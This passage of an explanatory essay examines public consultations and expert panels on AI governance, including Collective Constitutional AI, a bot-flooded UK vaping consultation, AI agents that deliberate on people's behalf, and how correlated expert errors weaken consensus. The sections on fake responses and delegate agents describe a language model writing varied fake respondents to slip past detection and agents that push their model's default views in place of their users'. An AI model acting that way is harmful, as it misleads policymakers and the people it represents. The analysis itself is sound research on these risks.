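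OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results, respond to them and attend a discussion with participants, but had not promised to adopt anything. Six participants took part in the discussion. The organisers had designed the process to find out which risks the public wanted AI companies to test for, but participants ranked oversight and governance above every specific risk. The organisers therefore broadened their recommendations beyond testing, for example by asking companies to monitor the effects of their models after release.

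Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to let about 1,000 American adults help write rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trains its models partly by having them judge answers against a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped.

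*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the study of this experiment, found that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics. Both were built for research, but the experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. According to the company's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this work.

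The consultation for France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 was larger, with more than 10,000 citizens taking part. The Future Society, a non-profit, organised it with four partners, including the French Digital Council and Make.org, a platform where people propose ideas and vote on each other's. The Future Society separately consulted over 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents, and asked them for detail on how to put policies into practice.

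The organisers combined the two parts into one list of five priorities: international governance, shared safety standards, education, environmental sustainability, and AI that serves the public interest. The Future Society's summary attributes these to "participants" or "the consultation" and gives no rule for weighing citizens' answers against experts'. The experts would have had about 2% of the total weight if every person had counted equally, but half if the two parts had counted equally, giving each expert as much influence as 50 citizens. The summary reports support for a "GreenAI Leaderboard" and a report card on companies' commitments, but readers cannot tell whether thousands of citizens wanted these or a few specialists suggested them.

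### Vague wishes and organisers' choices

Critics object that such exercises collect vague wishes from people who know little about the subject. The Odyssean Institute quotes several statements from the Collective Constitutional AI results, including "AI should be more convenient" and "AI should be controlled and have limits". Engineers would still have to decide what those limits are. The institute blames the organisers for not explaining the purpose of the task or the basic limitations of language models.

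Scoring statements by agreement across groups can make the problem worse. Hardly anyone objects to saying that AI should be "used to help (not hurt) people", which was among the top five statements in the 2023 alignment assembly. A proposal that a pharmacist must approve every order for opioids would be more useful to the health ministry, but it would divide participants and so rank lower.

Vague results give organisers more freedom in interpreting them. Organisers also choose which statements people see. In the alignment assembly, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also statements that it "could not action on", such as one saying that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. That statement is a political opinion, and because it was removed, other participants could not vote for it.

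The alignment assembly is also good evidence against part of this objection. The organisers wrote two-thirds of the statements, but participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked ones. The organisers also expected a list of risks to test for and instead got a demand for better governance. If the process had let them choose the answer, the result would probably have been closer to what they had planned.

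Vagueness matters less if the consultation is only a first step. The Computational Democracy Project says that organisers usually pass Polis results to a group of citizens, stakeholders or decision-makers for discussion, and that participants' statements tend to become more specific over time. Once a consultation had shown which dangers people care about, the health ministry could ask an assembly to decide which limits to set. It could also set its moderation rules in advance, as the alignment assembly's organisers did, publish them before the consultation opens, and list every statement it removes.

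This defence is weaker when the results go directly into a policy or a model's training. In that case, participants who agreed that AI should have limits have had no chance to say whether the organisers chose the right ones. The ministry could at least show participants its draft rules and ask them to vote again.

### Fake responses

One person can try to respond to an open consultation thousands of times. From October to December 2023, the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and restrict vaping. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which the government identified 90,835 (76%) as automated. These responses did not follow the path that a person filling in the form would have taken, and many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

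In October 2026, the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the episode as the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in an official consultation on health policy. Nearly all the fake responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), counting every response would have shown 81.3% of respondents opposing the restrictions, when 79.6% supported them once the fake responses were excluded.

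Maani and Gilmore could not establish who sent the responses. They also could not check the government's classification, because officials refused to release the technical data behind it. The study describes the responses only as automated, although several news reports blamed AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the responses contained only ticked boxes and that almost all answered just three questions, so a simple program could have produced them.

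A language model could give each fake respondent a different life story, writing style and set of answers, which would make the next campaign much harder to detect. Organisers can limit the number of responses from one address or require people to prove that they are human. But a researcher at the think tank Demos pointed out after the study appeared that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

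Even without the fakes, the remaining 27,921 responses are not representative. According to UK government figures, people aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of individual respondents but 8.7% of the population. Real people can also flood a consultation through organised campaigns, which accounted for 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier consultation on plain cigarette packaging. The number of responses on each side of an open consultation mostly measures how well each side mobilised. The arguments and evidence that people submit can still be useful, because their value does not depend on how many people sent them.

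Polis would be vulnerable in a different way, because its score lets a small group block a statement. Suppose someone adds 15 fake accounts to the 70 real participants in the earlier example. The accounts vote alike on at least seven statements, so the software puts them in their own group. If they all reject the pharmacist statement and support automatic prescription renewals, the pharmacist statement's score falls from 0.45 to 0.03 and the renewals statement moves ahead with 0.37. Organisers can reduce this danger by admitting only a recruited sample whose identities they have checked, but then other people cannot join.

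### AI agents that deliberate for people

Some researchers want AI agents to take part in consultations on people's behalf. An agent that had interviewed someone about their values could join hundreds of discussions that the person had no time for. Unlike the simulated experts described earlier, it would represent a particular person, who could correct it.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website that works this way. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges it knows enough to represent the user. It writes an opinion, may propose a statement for everyone to agree on, and ranks all the proposed statements. The website then compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer each one and picks a winner from the results.

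Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and the website recalculates the result. Every week it emails each user, for review, the recent action by their agent that another AI model rates most likely to misrepresent the user. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions.

Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions in the same discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote opinions from their general notes and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without an interview began with the phrase "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on outside systems were just as similar.

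The agents may therefore have been expressing the opinions their models usually produce rather than their users' views. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people who ask for such an interview may already have more unusual views. Still, the result is a serious problem for sending agents to discussions unsupervised, which is what would allow the method to reach so many people. If thousands of agents agree because they share a model, their agreement is weak evidence of what the people they represent think.

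The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, using AI models as judges. No method was best at both reflecting the agents' opinions and giving policymakers something they could act on, so vague agreement remains a problem even when agents hold the discussion.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues studied a similar idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* in November 2026. An agent interviews a person and then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent speaks once per round, and a separate AI model drafts a policy and revises it as they go. The researchers first tried the process on open-ended policy questions, with AI models playing the people. These simulated people accepted the drafts so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget among four AI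 safety priorities, where more money for one means less for the others.

They ran 5,947 of these discussions with simulated people to find out what gives an agent influence. They scored how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted, taking 100 minus half the total difference between the two. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40 points and the score is 80.

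Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred figures. Speaking later also increased their influence. Asking for exaggerated figures helped, but less than stating the figures they actually preferred. Whether an agent relied on logical argument or personal stories made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least.

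Someone who can afford a better model, or who knows that stubborn agents win, could therefore get more of what they want without a better case. Organisers could give every participant the same model and word limit and vary the speaking order. They would find it harder to stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn, because some people do feel strongly about the issue.

Anthis and colleagues then asked 746 Americans to try three processes in random order. Participants rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10:

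| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI model wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

The paper's abstract reports that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% for the final comparison in the table, using the paper's standardised results, and 40% for the ratings during the discussions. The agents closed 82% of the gap on fairness.

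None of the three processes included a discussion with other people, so the study cannot show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion among humans. They came from an online survey platform, and those who had used AI more were more satisfied with every process. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". Four in five were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

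Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss matters that companies and governments cannot make public, such as an unreleased model's weaknesses. But people could not then read what their agents had learned or why they had accepted a compromise, so they would lose the main safeguard in Habermolt's design, which is the chance to check and correct their agents.

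## Judging how much a result shows and to whom it applies

Experts may agree because they have read the same reports, just as AI agents may agree because they run on the same model. Readers of a phrase like "experts broadly agreed" therefore need to know how many agreed, who they were and how they reached their view.

### Reading a workshop report

In their paper on the 22-person workshop on AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues report "broad agreement" that benchmarks should fit specific risk scenarios and an "emerging consensus" that the field will need several risk models rather than one. They give no counts for either, so "broad agreement" could mean that 20 of the 22 people voted for the idea, or that four people raised it and nobody objected.

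The paper also mixes the workshop discussion with literature reviews and the authors' later analysis. Phrases such as "workshop participants raised concerns" and "we note" often show whose view is being reported, but not always. For example, the paper states that research on AI-simulated experts "was noted as promising", but either the participants or the authors could have noted this. It ends with six recommendations, including independent evaluators and legal protection for people who report risks in good faith, without showing which ones the participants supported.

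The distinction matters because the authors had a stake in the subject. The paper compares "two leading proposals" for modelling AI risk, one from SaferAI and its collaborators and one from a team at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Six of the paper's 11 authors had worked on one or the other, and its conclusion that the field needs several models suits both teams.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold must be clear around that threshold, while a model for comparing safeguards must show how each one interrupts an attack. This argument may be correct, and readers can judge it without knowing how many people accepted it. But describing it as an "emerging consensus" adds little support unless readers know how many people accepted it and how many of them had built one of the models.

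A more useful report might state (with invented figures) that 19 of 22 participants rated the statement privately, and that 14 agreed, three were neutral and two disagreed. It might add that six of the 14 had worked on one of the models, and that the two who disagreed feared regulators would pick whichever model gave the lowest risk. Readers could then give less weight to the votes of people with a stake, and consider an objection that would be lost if the report said only "consensus".

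According to the paper, participants did not agree on how often to update risk models, or on what standard of validation would justify using a model when the catastrophes it describes have never happened.

### Why agreeing experts are not independent witnesses

Even an exact count can overstate the evidence, because experts who rely on the same faulty report make the same mistake, and averaging their answers does not remove it.

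The formula used earlier for simulated experts measures the effect of such shared errors. Suppose the errors of *n* experts all have variance σ² and an average correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average estimate is

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* independent experts would have an error variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

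*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 20 experts with a correlation of 0.3, this is 20 / 6.7, or about 3.

| Number of experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent experts never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the experts' errors, no matter how large the group is. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains that adding experts reduces the error specific to each person but not the error they share. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 20 experts to 200 adds the equivalent of only 0.3 independent experts. Keeping 20 experts but choosing them so that the correlation falls to 0.1 adds almost four.

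In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) assumed that the sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution and found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- All the experts are equally accurate, and researchers take a simple average. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also assumes the same correlation between every pair of experts, but for a simple average only the mean correlation matters.
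- The correlation is between the experts' errors, not their answers. Twenty experts who all give the right answer agree perfectly but share no error.
- The experts have no constant bias. If all of them always underestimate AI progress by the same amount, *r* does not reflect this, and no number of experts will correct it.

Researchers can't measure *r* for AI catastrophes because they lack a large set of similar questions with known answers. The figure of 0.3 is therefore an illustration, and readers should try several values. The formula applies only to the accuracy of an estimate, not to the value of a list of considerations.

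Deference alone can produce a correlation of 0.3 between votes. In the model that *Bridging Dependence* (2026) uses, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgement. If everyone is equally likely to be right, the correlation between two votes is π², because the votes are linked only when both people copy the leader. A correlation of 0.3 therefore requires each person to have only a 55% chance of copying, which is plausible if a famous researcher speaks first.

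Unanimity is also weaker evidence that a group is right when its members' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the hidden variables that determine whether each adviser is right have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and at a correlation of 0.5 this rises to about once in 66. The same arithmetic applies to people.

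Separate studies can also share experts. Four of the workshop paper's authors co-wrote the 272-expert Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, and many of the Delphi study's authors served on its panel. Agreement between the two studies is therefore not wholly independent evidence.

### When two studies seem to disagree

In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when such an event would happen if it does, and experts gave a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher probability to what sounds like a much worse outcome.

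| | LEAP | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers collected** | May–June 2026 | September–November 2025 |
| **Cause** | Any AI-driven event | AI with dangerous capabilities |
| **Deaths required** | At least 50 | More than 1 million |
| **Or financial damage of** | $100 billion | $100 billion or more |
| **Or other harms** | None | Eight further kinds, such as global democratic collapse |
| **Deadline** | 2031 | 2030 |
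| **Figure reported** | Product of two medians | Mean |
| **Probability** | About 15% | 21.5% |

If both studies had counted the same kinds of harm, nobody could consistently have given both answers, because a catastrophe that kills a million people also kills 50. The deadlines don't explain the discrepancy, since LEAP's is later. Nor does the scope of the questions, since LEAP's covers every kind of AI-driven event, while the 21.5% is for only one of 24 risks.

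Part of the gap may come from the calculation, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' own products. Suppose three experts give an event a 30%, 62% and 90% chance of happening by 2050, and give a 60%, 10% and 25% chance that, if it does, it will happen by 2031. The medians are 62% and 25%, as in LEAP, and their product is 15.5%, but the median of the three experts' products is 18%.

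Comparing a mean with a median could matter more. If five experts answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 70%, their mean is 21.4% and their median is 10%. A few very worried panellists could therefore account for the whole gap. Anyone with the Delphi study's individual answers could check this by calculating their median.

The intangible harms are another likely explanation. The Delphi panel had ten ways to reach "catastrophic", and LEAP's had two. If each way had an independent 2% chance, two would give 4% and ten would give 18%. Real harms are not independent, so the difference would be smaller, but the Delphi panel's other answers suggest that intangible harms strongly affected its estimates. It gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information that AI spreads inadvertently. Such errors seem unlikely to kill a million people in five years, but a global breakdown of truth and trust also counts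 as catastrophic on the severity scale.

The wording may also have mattered, because LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi panel judged harm over five years, which could build up gradually. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expected $25 billion in 2026 even if AI progress is slow. Five years at that rate would come to $125 billion. AI would cause only part of this, but worldwide losses are larger, so a Delphi panellist could reach $100 billion without imagining any single disaster.

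The choice of panel can also greatly change the result. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, researchers picked 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The median of a mixed panel would depend mainly on which group had more members.

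The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, while LEAP's experts have more varied backgrounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Specialists in AI risk may well be more worried than this group. However, LEAP's question about harm events did not show the usual gap between worried experts and calmer superforecasters, who put the probability at 70% by 2050.

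The definition of the event matters a great deal. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same LEAP panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median expert gave at most a 1% chance by 2030, even if progress is rapid. The two studies are therefore compatible, but neither gives the probability that AI will kill a million people by 2030. Researchers could find out how much of the gap comes from wording and how much from the panels by randomly giving half of each panel LEAP's question and the other half the Delphi question.

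Saeri and colleagues write that their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a weak test for a figure of 21.5%, because anything from about 2% to 100% would pass. They are more careful about combining the 24 risks, and warn against inferring an overall chance of catastrophe from the separate estimates, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. For example, if the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%.

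### From one company to others

Readers can generalise from a study in two ways. They can draw a conclusion about a population, such as that 60% of European developers hold a view, but only if the sample represents that population. They can also take an explanation from one case and expect it to apply where the same causes are at work, which requires a good understanding of the case and of how other cases differ.

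The workshop in *Engaged AI Governance* is unsuitable for the first purpose. Its participants were eight employees of a start-up that makes software for training and guiding industrial workers. Even a random sample of eight developers could miss a minority view, and these eight had the same employer, products and governance officer, who led the research.

The study is more useful for finding an explanation. The researchers drew 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act, on topics such as documentation, data and human oversight. Three groups of developers described what they already did about each requirement and suggested how to meet it. Everyone then set priorities together. The researchers surveyed participants before and after the workshop and followed how three of the requirements were put into practice.

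The developers reacted to the requirements in three ways. They saw some as matching what they already wanted to do for the product, some as describing what they were already doing, and some as mere administration. They prioritized requirements that helped their own work or users, and saw those meant for outside verification as box-ticking. The researchers conclude that teams may comply only superficially unless they understand how a rule improves the system or protects its users.

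This explanation may not apply to a company in different circumstances. The start-up's products were not in the Act's high-risk categories, so the developers were considering rules that did not yet bind them. The company also had a certified AI management system, so its leaders already took governance seriously. At a medical device company, an auditor may be able to block a sale, and developers may care about verification even if it does nothing for users.

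Such a company would be a better test of the explanation than a second start-up much like the first. If its developers also treated verification as box-ticking, the explanation would be stronger, because it would have held under conditions that favour a different result. If the developers took verification seriously, researchers would have to add a condition about enforcement. Researchers could also test the cause directly by telling half the developers that a requirement to keep logs is meant to help find bugs, and the other half that it is meant to provide evidence for auditors.

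### How long a judgement lasts

Judgements about AI can go out of date before they are published. Saeri and colleagues collected their last answers in November 2025 and published them in June 2026. The superforecasters' most common view of how AI will affect society by 2040 changed between two LEAP surveys less than a year apart. In the earlier survey, 38% thought "technology of the decade" was the most likely description. In the later one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 43% chose "technology of the century".

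A forecast with a fixed deadline also changes simply because time passes. Suppose the 21.5% chance of catastrophe by September 2030 was correct in September 2025 and the risk was the same every year, which works out to about 4.7% a year. After a year without a catastrophe, the chance for the remaining four years would be about 17.6%. Anyone who still quotes 21.5% then is implying that the annual risk has risen. It may have, given how fast AI has improved, but the original survey cannot show that.

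Other findings last longer. Developers will still be unable to recall open weights, whatever next year's models can do. A citizens' assembly's view on how many medication errors are acceptable may hold for years, unless members based it on an assumption about what AI agents can do. Changes in the law can also make a finding obsolete. The technical standards for the AI Act were still unfinished when the start-up held its workshop, and developers may find a vague duty easier to accept once a standard explains how to meet it.

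Participants in the risk-modelling workshop generally agreed that updates should follow new evidence, not only a fixed schedule. Jackson and colleagues list possible triggers, including a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack and the failure of an assumption in the risk model. They suggest recording the assumptions behind each estimate and the evidence for them. For example, a hospital study might record that its experts assumed AI agents could not work through a night shift without supervision. If an agent later did so, readers would know which estimates to stop using.

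### The convenor's influence

The people who fund, organise and write up a study can influence its result without changing anyone's answers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, and two of the study's authors list the bank as their affiliation. According to the paper, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data.

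Nothing suggests that the bank distorted the results. But a funder could influence them more by reviewing the design than by reviewing the final text, because the design determined which risks and sectors the experts rated and how much financial loss counted as catastrophic. Researchers whose funder reviews their work can publish the funder's comments and the changes they made in response.

Organisers also influence results by deciding what participants discuss. Before the start-up's workshop, the lead researcher and the company's chief technology officer agreed on the requirements and participants. The researchers left out requirements that mainly concerned the company's leadership, such as how it allocates resources. This was sensible for a workshop on developers' work, but it made developers less likely to identify a lack of staff as the main obstacle. The researchers limited their own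 influence by bringing in an outside co-facilitator, and a senior researcher from outside the company reviewed the design every week.

Qualifications in a paper can disappear when its results are publicised. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call 10% a "descriptive reference level", "not an objective threshold", and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across that level. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states in its summary that 18 of 24 risks "have more than a 10% chance" of catastrophic outcomes, although it notes nearby that this is the experts' judgement. An article by MIT's business school, Sloan, has the heading "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds".

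The researchers are partly responsible for that heading, since they make the comparison with tolerable risk in their own discussion. They cite guidance connected with two American agencies, including a Bureau of Reclamation document on dam safety. Engineers can compare a dam with others that have failed and count the people who live below it. The Delphi figures are not based on any such record, and they include loss of privacy and democratic collapse as well as deaths.

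Some organisers state the limits of their method. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used expert groups "inspired" by the Delphi method for a report on advanced AI, and says it does not present the report as a universally replicable method. Readers should therefore treat the conclusions as the arguments of an informed group, not as a measurement that another team could repeat.

### Reporting guidelines and a checklist

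Health researchers have developed checklists of what a study should disclose, and most of the items apply just as well to AI governance. ACCORD, published in 2024, has 35 items for studies that use consensus methods, such as Delphi and nominal groups. The items cover how researchers chose the panel, how they defined consensus, how many people answered in each round, and how they changed or dropped statements. They also cover funding and conflicts of interest.

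COREQ, which Tong, Sainsbury and Craig published in 2007, is a 32-item checklist for reporting interviews and focus groups. Eight items concern the researchers, including their relationship with the participants and their interest in the subject. Fifteen concern the study design, including how many people refused to take part, who else was in the room and whether the researchers recorded the sessions. The remaining nine concern analysis and reporting, including how many people coded the data and whether participants commented on the findings.

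These checklists expose omissions that are easy to miss in a well-written paper. Under ACCORD, the risk-modelling paper would have to define "emerging consensus", and Saeri and colleagues would have to choose between the different consensus rules in their paper and supplement. *Engaged AI Governance* does well on COREQ's questions about the researcher's position. But a study can disclose everything and still have asked the wrong people, so a complete checklist does not show that the study is good. Studies of AI should also state which AI systems were available when participants answered.

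A reader with ten minutes can ask the following questions about a report based on any of these methods:

1. What exactly does it claim: that a consideration exists, that a group holds a view, that a forecast is accurate or that a choice is legitimate?
2. Who took part, who declined or dropped out, and who is missing?
3. What was the exact question, including the definitions, the deadline and the answer options?
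4. How many people supported each finding, and what did the others think?
5. Did participants answer privately before they heard from each other, and how much of their information came from the same sources?
6. Is the main figure a mean or a median, and how widely did the answers vary?
7. Which conclusions came from the participants and which from the authors?
8. Who paid for the study, chose the agenda and wrote the summary, and what did they stand to gain?
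9. When did participants answer, and what has changed since?
10. Which other people or cases does the result apply to, and what finding would show that it does not?
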